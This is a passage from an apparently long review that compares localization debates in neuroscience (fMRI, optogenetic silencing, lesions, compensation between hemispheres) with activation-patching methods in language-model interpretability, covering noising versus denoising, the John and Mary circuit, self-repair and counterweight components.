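Noble and colleagues think the evidence favours the second option in each pair for much of the brain, though they expect more specialization in basic sensory processing and automatic reactions. As evidence of reuse, they cite studies that pool many experiments and find most areas active in several kinds of task. But this evidence is flawed because people's brains differ in layout. Averaging across a group can make two tasks seem to share a region when they activate separate regions in every individual (Fedorenko, 2013). Pooling the peaks of activity from many published studies has the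 same effect, so the standard methods can hide localization as well as exaggerate it.

The cycle is plausible, but Noble and colleagues don't measure it. They don't count how many studies took their regions from earlier work, or compare fields that had convenient alternatives with fields that didn't. They also describe other pressures toward localizationism. Medicine had done well by finding single causes, such as a blocked artery behind chest pain, and psychiatry hoped to do the same. The US National Institutes of Health funded the search for biological causes of mental illness, and researchers and funders often wrote about local circuits. Any of these could have kept localizationism popular even if researchers had used a different method of analysis.

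### The case for specialized regions

Localizationism is also much older than brain imaging, though imaging may have strengthened it. In the 19th century, doctors linked language to particular areas by studying patients with brain damage, and Noble and colleagues accept that localizationism was already the dominant view when imaging arrived. Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, traces the debate over localization back nearly two centuries in *Functional specificity in the human brain* (2010). She puts the phrenologists, who assigned mental faculties to separate organs of the brain, and the surgeon Paul Broca on one side, and defenders of distributed processing such as Pierre Flourens and Karl Lashley on the other.

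Kanwisher is the best-known defender of specialized regions. The Kanwisher Lab lists areas that respond very specifically to faces, places, bodies, speech or music, and others that respond when people think about someone else's thoughts or understand a sentence. It says each area is in about the same place in virtually every normal person. According to the McGovern Institute's *Illuminating the architecture of the mind* (2024), she still thinks specialized systems underlie distinct mental functions.

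The massive-averaging studies are weaker evidence against this position than they might seem. Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues compared a task with rest and found that activity changed across nearly the whole brain. Claims that a region is specialized for faces instead compare its response to faces with its response to other things people might look at. A region can respond a little to almost any task and still respond far more to faces than to houses or tools.

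Evidence from outside imaging also supports the face area. *Distinct Resting‐State Connectomes for Face and Scene Perception Predict Individual Task Performance* cites patients who lost the ability to recognise faces, and neurons in the corresponding region of macaque brains that respond almost exclusively to faces. It also cites work by Josef Parvizi and colleagues, who passed a current through the face area of a patient with implanted electrodes and found that the faces he was looking at appeared to distort. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence than any scan that the area matters for seeing faces, but it doesn't show that the area works alone. Noble and colleagues warn that stimulating one spot can disturb the whole system and may reveal only the most critical parts of a network, and activation patching has the same limitation.

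The face area is a good test of the cycle that Noble and colleagues describe, because so many studies have taken it as a target from earlier work. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* makes this very easy, with a procedure that finds the areas for faces, scenes, bodies, language and several other functions in each person within 14 minutes. Its developers checked each region's selectivity on data that they had not used to find it, so a region that responded to faces only by chance would have failed. Later work has also corrected the description of the face area as a single region. In *Functionally and structurally distinct fusiform face area(s) in over 1000 participants*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) mapped face areas in 1,053 people and found two separate areas in about 69% of brain hemispheres. But neither the selectivity check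 nor the mapping would reveal a weak contribution from the rest of the brain.

Researchers don't have to use brain scans to draw localized maps. Pattern analysis uses the same recordings but tests whether many voxels together distinguish one condition from another, even if no single voxel does. It generally needs no blurring, although Stelzer and colleagues note that one popular version exaggerates the size of the informative areas. Network analysis measures how activity in different regions rises and falls together. *A cortical hierarchy of localized and distributed processes* combined network measures with ordinary response strengths across 24 task conditions and 360 regions, and found both localized and distributed processing.

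Noble and colleagues say that localizing methods remain among the most common in the field, even though computers can now handle the alternatives. Slow computers may explain why researchers adopted those methods, but they don't explain well why so many still use them. Researchers may do so partly because of habit and funding, and partly because they keep finding areas like the face area when they test for them.

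## Did optogenetics change theories of the brain, or only the experiments?

Optogenetics lets neuroscientists test whether a task requires a particular brain area, which fMRI cannot do. They give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein, either with a virus or by breeding animals that carry the gene. Light then switches those neurons on or off within milliseconds while the animal behaves. Optogenetics is the closest neuroscience comes to ablation and activation patching.

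Researchers can silence a small region of cortex, the brain's outer layer, by putting a silencing protein in its excitatory neurons or by using light to excite its inhibitory neurons, which then quieten the others. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared eight methods in awake mice. Exciting inhibitory neurons with a weak laser reduced the firing of nearby excitatory neurons by more than 80%. But the silencing extended about a millimetre, much further than the light, because neurons around the target lost input they normally received from it. When the light went off, neurons typically fired more than usual for a while. Patching is cleaner in this respect, because overwriting one attention head's output changes only what the network goes on to compute from it.

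### From "silencing stops it" to "this performs it"

*Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports a typical experiment. Mice learned to reach for a food pellet, grab it and eat it. Suddenly silencing their cortex prevented the movement or froze it midway, but didn't affect untrained movements of the same limb. When the silencing ended, trained, hungry mice made the whole movement, even without a pellet. The researchers concluded that cortical activity was necessary and sufficient for the skill.

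Gomez-Marin argues in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* that such results establish only that a behaviour depends on a circuit in a setting the experimenter arranged. They do not show how the animal normally produces the behaviour. According to Gomez-Marin, neuroscientists tend to infer more. They call a circuit necessary if inhibiting it abolishes the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it evokes the behaviour. When both hold, they call the circuit the cause and regard the behaviour as more or less explained.

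Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, illustrate the gap with an old riddle: if removing a transistor makes a radio noisier, is the transistor's function to reduce noise? They also point out that an intervention does not establish causation at every link in a chain. If a researcher controls the neurons that run from area A to area B and the animal's behaviour changes, the experiment shows that those neurons influence both B and the behaviour. It doesn't show that activity in B produces the behaviour, because the effect may travel by another route.

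Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, defend the terms "necessary" and "sufficient" against a proposal to abandon them in neuroscience, noting that geneticists have long used them. The terms do little harm if they only describe what happened in an experiment. But The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study* warns that even this description can change with the set-up. In a different social situation, for example, a connected brain region may be in a different state, so activating the same neurons may have a different effect.

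### A skill that survives the loss of the area

Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found two cases in which the usual inference fails. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the discovery began when the neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex while injecting a drug, and decided to destroy that part of it completely. Ten days later the rat could still perform a task that temporary silencing had disrupted.

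Otchy and colleagues studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat had developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers injected five of them with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, in the part of motor cortex that controls the preferred paw. The rats' timing became much worse and their movements lost their usual shape. Two of the five later received larger doses and earned no rewards.

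In five other rats, the team used optogenetics to activate the area instead of silencing it. Turning on the light at the first lever press, for either 50 milliseconds or a full second, disrupted the sequence. The same light caused no visible movement when the rats were resting.

These results seem to show that motor cortex performs the skill, but rats that had permanently lost the area could still do the task when the team first tested them, five to ten days after surgery. Most of the lesion evidence comes from an earlier study by the same laboratory. The lesions removed far more tissue than the drug reached, but did less lasting harm. Relearning can't easily explain why the rats could still do the task, because they had no chance to practise and each rat went back to its own earlier movements.

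The team then turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits are much better understood. An area called Nif sends excitatory input to another called HVC, which generates the timing of the song. After the researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five finches, the birds sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later. When the researchers instead silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, the song broke down into something like the babbling of a young finch. The same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the disruption was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

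To see what happened in between, the researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. They analysed the four of eleven birds in which the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif. HVC's background activity fell immediately and recovered over several hours. The birds sang again after 1.3 hours on average, but some of their first songs were badly degraded. Even when a song sounded right, HVC's activity pattern was very different from before. The song was back to normal by the second day, and by the third day the remaining difference in HVC was no larger than the recordings' usual drift.

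Across all the birds, larger lesions disturbed HVC more. This suggests that losing Nif's input caused the disturbance, since a non-specific effect of the current would not depend so closely on how much of Nif was destroyed. The team also simulated HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each triggering the next. In the simulation, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold without Nif's input, so activity travelled slowly and often stopped early. Gradually adjusting the thresholds restored the activity. The birds' songs also slowed down and broke off early, then recovered, but the researchers could not rule out other mechanisms.

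Otchy and colleagues call an area permissive if a behaviour needs its activity in the short term but gets no essential information from it. An instructive area supplies information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. They conclude that Nif and rat motor cortex are permissive for these learned skills. Their case is strongest for the finches, where they observed both the downstream disturbance and its recovery, though in only four birds. Nobody had identified the circuit that runs the rats' lever sequence, so that explanation is less certain for them. The mouse cortex may well be instructive for reaching, but silencing alone can't establish that.

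This distinction is harder to test in a trained neural network. Its weights stay fixed while researchers examine it, so it can't recalibrate over several days as HVC did. Removing a component permanently therefore gives the same result as removing it for one run. To imitate the finch experiment, a researcher would have to train the damaged network further, perhaps on data that don't include the task.

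Lesions can also mislead. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) point out in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that other circuits can take over an instructive role. Temporary silencing gives them less time to do so, and may therefore be a better guide to what an area normally does. In the rodent studies they review, animals could still detect sounds after permanent lesions of auditory cortex, whereas temporary silencing caused mild to severe impairment. The difference could arise because silencing disturbs other areas, or because animals with lesions learn to manage without auditory cortex. The studies also used different methods, which makes their results harder to compare.

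Compensation can even begin while an area is still silenced. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced a parietal area called LIP in one hemisphere, in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. This biased the animals' decisions about what they saw, but the bias faded rapidly despite continued silencing, and it was smaller in later sessions. Someone who looked only at the later trials might wrongly conclude that LIP had no part in the decisions.

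Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, told Scientific American that he was not surprised by the difference between temporary and permanent manipulations. The brain operates on several timescales, he said, so any one manipulation may show only part of how it works. Ölveczky distinguished between showing that a circuit can perform a function and showing that it normally does, but he did not say that other studies were wrong.

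### Unnatural patterns of activity

Jazayeri and Afraz explain geometrically why some interventions are hard to interpret. Suppose two neurons' firing rates always add up to 10 spikes per second. On a graph with one axis for each neuron, all their natural states lie on a line. Moving them from (7, 3) to (2, 8) keeps them on the line, but driving both to 10 or silencing both takes them off it. With more neurons, the line becomes a surface in a higher-dimensional space. Jazayeri and Afraz call this surface the intrinsic manifold. They recommend interventions that stay on it, because researchers may learn little about normal behaviour from the effects of a pattern that never occurs naturally.

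Jazayeri and Afraz address the objection that an experiment must break some natural relationship to separate cause from coincidence. They reply that an intervention can keep the chosen neurons in a natural pattern while breaking their relationship with the rest of the brain. A patched-in activation is also natural in this sense, though it may never occur alongside the other activations in the run that receives it. Steering doesn't guarantee a natural pattern, because the experimenter can give the vector any strength.

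They also worry that experiments may perturb the brain at the wrong scale. Someone who studied a clock by pushing single atoms around would struggle to discover that it had cogwheels. In the brain, the equivalent of a cogwheel could be a few cells for a simple reflex and a large circuit for memory. Still, testing many small parts sometimes works. They cite a study of fruit fly larvae in which researchers perturbed neurons at random, on a large scale, and matched particular movements to particular sets of neurons. They doubt that this would work for flexible behaviour in a large brain, because there are too many combinations to search. In the Simons Foundation's *In Search of the Cogwheels of the Brain*, Jazayeri warns that "being too dedicated to our tools is a dangerous thing", though he says he is not criticising perturbation studies.

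### Answering an easier question

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue that technology has encouraged neuroscientists to treat manipulation as understanding. It is hard to explain how the brain produces a behaviour, including what problem the animal has to solve and what procedure it follows. Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, they suggest that researchers often replace this question, without noticing, with the easier one of whether changing certain neurons changes the behaviour. The wording of papers can hide the swap. After showing that a circuit affects a behaviour, researchers may add that it "mediates", "regulates" or "underlies" the behaviour, which sounds like an explanation but only repeats the result.

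Their best example of the alternative is how barn owls locate sounds in the dark. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right one. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears travel along paths with different delays to a row of neurons, each of which fires only when both signals arrive together. If the sound reaches the left ear 0.1 milliseconds early, the neuron that fires is the one whose left-hand path is 0.1 milliseconds slower. Which neuron fires therefore indicates where the sound came from. Biologists later found delay lines and coincidence detectors in the owl's brain, though gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that recordings and anatomy alone would have produced such a complete explanation.

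Krakauer and colleagues don't reject optogenetics, and one of their other examples relies on it. People with Parkinson's disease move slowly because they lose the chemical messenger dopamine, but knowing this doesn't explain why the loss slows them down. Behavioural tests suggested that patients had lost some of their implicit motivation to move fast. This led to experiments in mice, where researchers found cells whose activity tracked the vigour of movement. Suppressing those cells with light reduced that vigour. Krakauer and colleagues want a more pluralistic neuroscience, in which behavioural research provides understanding and interventions test causes. They think the behavioural work should come first for most questions.

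Their argument rests on examples, including a study in which standard neuroscience methods failed to explain a microprocessor. They don't measure whether behavioural research declined as optogenetics spread, or whether the tool was responsible. They are also sceptical of moving from single neurons to large groups, because recording from more neurons doesn't supply a theory of what those neurons compute, so their complaint isn't mainly about localization. Vilas and colleagues make a similar complaint about interpretability, which would apply to fifty attention heads as much as to one.

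### Silencing one hemisphere, then both

Optogenetics can also test whether a function is redundant. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied mice that were preparing to move their tongues. Before the movement, neurons in premotor cortex hold a pattern of activity that depends on what the mouse is about to do. When the researchers silenced much of this area in one hemisphere, the pattern soon returned, but it did not return when they silenced both hemispheres. They also cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres connecting the hemispheres, and found that each side could maintain the pattern independently. After the cut, however, a silenced side no longer recovered, according to Yirka (2016), in *Mouse study shows how fault tolerance works in the brain*.

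If researchers had silenced only one hemisphere at a time, they might have concluded that neither mattered much. Silencing both at once showed that each could restore the other. That combination was easy to think of because the brain has two matching halves, but researchers have no such hint about which pairs of attention heads to test.

A follow-up showed that when two places hold similar information, one cannot always take over for the other. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, had mice feel an object with their whiskers, wait 1.7 seconds, and then lick left or right depending on its position. The pattern of activity in either hemisphere predicted the upcoming choice. Briefly silencing one hemisphere lowered accuracy only from 83.9% to 77.3% on average, but mice differed widely. In some, each hemisphere kept its pattern while the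 other was silent. In others, silencing the left erased the pattern on the right, but silencing the right barely affected the left. In these mice, the pattern did not recover in either hemisphere after the left had been silenced.

The left hemisphere led in these lopsided cases, probably because the mice used their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left side of the brain. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the right hemisphere led instead. A researcher who only read out the plan from brain activity would have found it on both sides and missed this difference. Someone who silenced one side in a single mouse might have generalized from an unrepresentative animal.

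In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, silencing a frontal area on one side of the brain at first made four mice slow to look towards the opposite side. They recovered after about four days of repeated silencing as the matching area in the other hemisphere took over, but the problem returned when the researchers silenced that area too.

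| | Average reaction time with light | Without light |
|---|---|---|
| One side silenced, first day | 1.69 s | 0.89 s |
| One side silenced, after recovery | 0.83 s | 0.59 s |
| Both sides silenced, after recovery | 1.27 s | 0.45 s |

The other hemisphere had evidently taken over. In a neural network, other components may make up for a missing one within a single run.

Researchers can run this kind of test without light. Slonina and colleagues describe a study that used cooling to silence two neighbouring parts of auditory cortex. Silencing both caused the deficits in locating sounds that scientists had often attributed to the primary area alone, but silencing either one alone did not. Fairly old tools can therefore reveal a redundant mechanism, if researchers think to disable the right parts together.

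### Do new tools cause scientific revolutions?

The philosopher John Bickle argues that convenient intervention tools steer which hypotheses researchers test, at least in neuroscience. He is responding to Thomas Kuhn, who held that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a set of accepted concepts and practices. On Kuhn's account, a revolution occurs when anomalies accumulate until an incompatible paradigm replaces the old one. Bickle thinks that real revolutions in neuroscience have come instead from new experimental tools, including gene manipulation and optogenetics.

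Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, accepts that optogenetics transformed experiments but denies that it changed the field's concepts. In one celebrated study, researchers made mice drink by using it to stimulate the subfornical organ, and press releases announced the discovery of the brain's drinking circuit. Scientists had linked this area to drinking since at least 1970 and already knew that stimulating it could trigger drinking. The study newly showed that the area contained two groups of neurons with opposite effects. Another highly cited study used light to test a theory of two movement pathways that dated from the early 1990s. Parker regards both as valuable work within existing theories.

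Many users of optogenetics agreed. When Michael Häusser and Sheena Josselyn were asked whether it had produced a major breakthrough in fundamental understanding, Häusser answered "not yet" and Josselyn called the results "confirmatory". Edward Boyden, who helped develop optogenetics, wrote that it had caused no major paradigm shift but had made circuits easier to study. Häusser had also written that optogenetics had caused "a revolution in neuroscience". Häusser's two statements are compatible if the revolution was in what experimenters could do, so Bickle and Parker disagree partly about what counts as a revolution.

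The history of cortical localization is a more substantial test. For centuries, scholars had placed the mental faculties in the brain's fluid-filled cavities. At the beginning of the 19th century, Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, placed them in separate areas of the cortex. He claimed he could detect these areas from bumps on the skull. His method was worthless, but others could test his theory. Parker concludes that this paradigm shift did not depend on any new technique.

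But Parker's own account gives techniques a larger part in what followed. Albrecht von Haller had found the cortex unresponsive to mechanical and chemical stimulation, and in the 1820s Pierre Flourens found little by pricking it with a needle. In 1870 Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig stimulated the cortex of dogs electrically and made them move. Parker describes this work as the decisive support for localization. Gall's idea came before their experiments, but electrical stimulation helped persuade other scientists that something like it was true.

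A tool can also serve both sides of a dispute. In the late 19th century, Camillo Golgi's stain let anatomists see individual nerve cells in detail. Golgi thought it showed a continuous network, while Santiago Ramón y Cajal used it to argue that neurons were separate. Cajal made progress partly by choosing simpler nervous systems and younger animals, in which the anatomy was easier to follow.

If Bickle is right, a convenient method can change what a whole field believes, and the popularity of patching could eventually produce a theory of neural networks that suits patching. Parker's history suggests that researchers more often already have the theory when they adopt the tool. In that case, the preference for localized explanations probably owes much to older ideas about parts and functions, and new software alone won't remove it. But a tool can still reinforce an existing theory, as Noble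 and colleagues argue brain imaging did for localizationism. Parker warns that optogenetics could become "Maslow's hammer", a tool that scientists use because they have it rather than because it addresses a fundamental question.

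## Can activation patching tell a local mechanism from a distributed one?

An experimenter can patch in two directions, and the choice affects which components look important. Both use a clean prompt, on which the network shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. In noising, the experimenter inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the behaviour requires the original activation. In denoising, the experimenter inserts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. The invented John and Mary example, in which one head restored 0.30 of the behaviour, used denoising.

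### AND and OR mechanisms

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with two small mechanisms. Suppose parts A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. In an AND mechanism the output needs both parts, while in an OR mechanism either part is enough.

| Mechanism | Direction | Patch A | Patch B | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Noising | breaks it | breaks it | breaks it |
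| AND | Denoising | no effect | no effect | restores it |
| OR | Noising | no effect | no effect | breaks it |
| OR | Denoising | restores it | restores it | restores it |

Noising single parts finds both halves of the AND mechanism and misses both halves of the OR mechanism. Denoising does the opposite. Noising is now the usual choice, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), so researchers are most likely to miss redundant parts.

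Running both directions separates these two cases, but it can still miss a slightly larger mechanism. Suppose the output needs any two of three parts. Noising one part leaves two intact, so the behaviour survives. Denoising one part restores only that part, so the behaviour doesn't return. Patching one part at a time therefore shows no effect in either direction, even though the behaviour depends entirely on these three parts.

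A successful denoising patch can also make a mechanism look smaller than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Denoising the head alone has no effect. The resulting map highlights only the neuron, although the computation also needs the head and both words. Denoising therefore finds a point that the necessary information passes through, which may be well after the network computed it.

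### Why separate effects need not add up

Real components have graded effects, and an interaction term captures how they combine. Suppose the output is

y = a + b + c·ab

where a and b are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and c is the strength of the interaction. The clean output is 2 + c and the corrupted output is 0. Noising a alone lowers the output from 2 + c to 1, an effect of 1 + c. Denoising a alone raises the output from 0 to 1, an effect of 1. The same holds for b.

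| c | Effect of patching both | Sum of the two noising effects | Sum of the two denoising effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| +2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The separate effects add up to the joint effect only when c is zero. With c = −1, the formula is an OR mechanism, and noising either part alone has no effect. With c = +2, summing the effects of noising each part counts the interaction twice. Summing the denoising effects leaves it out, because neither patch alone turns both parts on.

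Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved a general version of this for transformers. A component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction between the component and all the information that reaches the output around it. Every component has such a bypass because the residual stream carries information past it. The interaction is zero if the later layers add the change in the component to the change in the bypass, and it is usually small when the clean and corrupted prompts are very similar.

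They then ranked the attention heads of several models by each kind of effect and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. On a task where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.996. On the John and Mary task, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

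They also found a case where testing parts separately understates their joint importance. In one task, GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both together lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 sum of the separate effects. The researchers who first described this circuit had not ablated its parts in combination.

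This also weakens a common test of circuit-finding methods, which is to run them on small transformers compiled from written programs, so that the right answer is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such programs, so a method could score well on them and still fail on a trained model.

### The circuit for John and Mary

The circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2022 remains the best-studied example, partly because they went beyond testing single components. They sorted its 26 heads into seven classes. Three of these heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three together, the difference between the names' scores fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that affected the output after this ablation, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers".

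"Interpretability in the Wild" proposed three tests for a circuit, including faithfulness and minimality. Faithfulness measures how well the circuit performs the task when the experimenter ablates every head outside it. The paper's circuit kept 87% of the original score difference (3.10 out of 3.56). Minimality requires that every head in the circuit matter in at least one setting, and each one passed, with an effect of at least 1%.

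Completeness is a harder test, in which the experimenter removes the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network, then checks whether the two still perform alike. If the network has a spare mechanism that the circuit leaves out, the network will do much better. The circuit passed when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the circuit and the network differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an interpretation for them.

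A simpler circuit with no backup heads (faithfulness gap 0.1) was about as faithful as the full circuit (gap 0.46). Faithfulness alone would therefore have given no reason to include the backup heads. It can show that a small set of heads is enough for the task, but not that the rest of the network couldn't do it too.

The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the network relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gave away the drink, and GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

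Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 26 heads again in both directions, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. The table shows four of these heads, with each one's rank among all 144. Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head and role | Denoising effect | Rank | Noising effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9, copies the right name | +2.58 | 1 | +0.29 | 12 |
| 9.6, copies the right name | +1.09 | 2 | −0.47 | 142 |
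| 5.5, helps detect the repeated name | +0.02 | 19 | +1.08 | 2 |
| 8.6, shifts attention off the repeated name | −0.02 | 133 | +1.21 | 1 |

Someone who only denoised would conclude that the network copies names and would miss most of the mechanism that picks the right one. Noising would reveal that mechanism, but someone who used it alone might decide that head 9.6 was harmful. Both experiments' results would be accurate.

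The second look also showed that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working, so they look more like ordinary contributors than backups. Other backup heads did respond. Ablating the name movers raised head 10.2's effect from 0.05 to 0.31 and moved head 11.2 from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping by 0.24. These two heads account for about four-fifths of the summed increase across all eight backup heads.

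Even the circuit's boundary depends on which other heads are active. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the score difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

### Self-repair in larger models

Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 small had backups because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation in *The Hydra Effect*, where they found the same behaviour in a DeepMind model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout.

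They compared two measures of an attention layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and all later layers run on the altered input. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. When a middle layer was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, so a layer that directly contributed 1.0 would appear to contribute about 0.3. Part of the recovery came from another attention layer increasing its contribution. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score and lowered it less after the ablation.

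Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from the model's own training data. In several model families, the network partly compensated for the ablation of many later-layer heads, but the amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens the network hardly compensated, and on others it overcompensated, so that ablating a useful head improved the prediction.

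Possibly 30% of the repair came from rescaling, not from a backup component taking over the ablated head's job. Before the network computes its final scores, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Ablating a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had any single explanation.

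Self-repair also comes from the two heads that lower the score of whichever name the network is about to predict in the John and Mary task. After ablation, the name movers no longer promote "Mary", so these two heads lower its score less. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they account for 39% of the self-repair that follows ablation of the name movers.

### Backups or counterweights?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) think most self-repair works as it does with those two heads. On their account, the components that seem to take over were already opposing the ablated one in the normal run, and ablation only removes what they were opposing.

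An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the strength of the signal. They used pairs of true and false statements, which four models with 7 to 9 billion weights had to classify. They set an important neuron to its normal value (a dose of 1), to the midpoint between its values on the two statements (0), to its value on the opposite statement (−1), and to points in between. For each later unit they then measured its contribution to the right answer. They propose that

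contribution = baseline + slope × dose

Suppose a unit has a baseline of 1 and a slope of −2. It contributes −1 in the normal run, +1 at the midpoint and +3 when the signal is reversed. The unit goes from opposing the right answer to supporting it, but it follows the same linear rule throughout. The contribution of a backup that switches on would instead stay level and then rise after some point.

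Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights, meaning their slope was negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two further doses with a median error of at most 9% of each unit's range. On the John and Mary task, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in the larger models, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

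This is good evidence that much apparent backup behaviour is proportional, at least on these tasks. But it covers a narrow set of units, because Ahmad and colleagues chose them for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity. The test also can't rule out that the response follows some other smooth curve, and the response levelled off at more extreme doses.

Their paper also reports a local result. Setting just one or two neurons to the values they take on the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of each model's preference for the right answer. A mechanism can have a dominant part and still involve dozens of other parts that add to its effect or counteract it.

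Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers often oppose each other even when nobody intervenes. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, while layers further apart were mostly unrelated or in agreement. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction accordingly.

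GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern. Much of what researchers know about patching comes from GPT-2 small, and its components may be easier to study separately than those of newer models.

What a distributed explanation should contain depends on whether the compensating parts are backups or counterweights. Backups give the network two ways to do the same job, while counterweights belong to one mechanism whose output is a balance between opposing parts. In both cases, ablating one component makes its contribution look smaller than it was.

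### How the corruption and the metric change the map

A patch measures only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt partly decides which components an experimenter can find. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared adding random noise to the prompt's starting vectors with substituting different words, and found that the two methods could identify different components as important. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than a well-known earlier experiment used, the model still gave the right answer.

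The choice of corrupted prompt can greatly change a head's measured effect. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, head 5.5 had the second-largest noising effect of all 144 heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the prompt by swapping the two names, head 5.5 and the other three heads of its class dropped out of the top 26. After a swap, the original and corrupted prompts both contain a repeated name, so a head that helps detect repetition does nearly the same thing in each.

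The choice of metric also affects which components seem important. Suppose a component adds 2 to the right answer's logit. This raises a probability of 30% to 76%, but a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%. The component did the same thing both times, but ranking components by the change in probability would put it near the top in one experiment and near the bottom in the other. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits, although they suggest computing several metrics and checking whether they agree.

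Accuracy is a particularly poor metric for finding a distributed mechanism. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is −2.5 without five components that each add 1, and +2.5 with all of them. Noising one component lowers the difference to +1.5, which leaves the answer right, and denoising one raises it only to −1.5, which leaves the answer wrong. Measured by accuracy, no single component has an effect in either direction, even though each contributes a fifth of the total change in logit difference. If a sixth component added 3 by itself, denoising it alone would make the answer right, so under accuracy it could appear to account for the whole effect.

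### A direction that works by an unused route

Researchers can also patch only one direction within an activation, which should help when a component carries several pieces of information at once. But in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, also from 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argue that such a patch can change a network's behaviour through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

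A network with three neurons is enough to show how. Its output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3.

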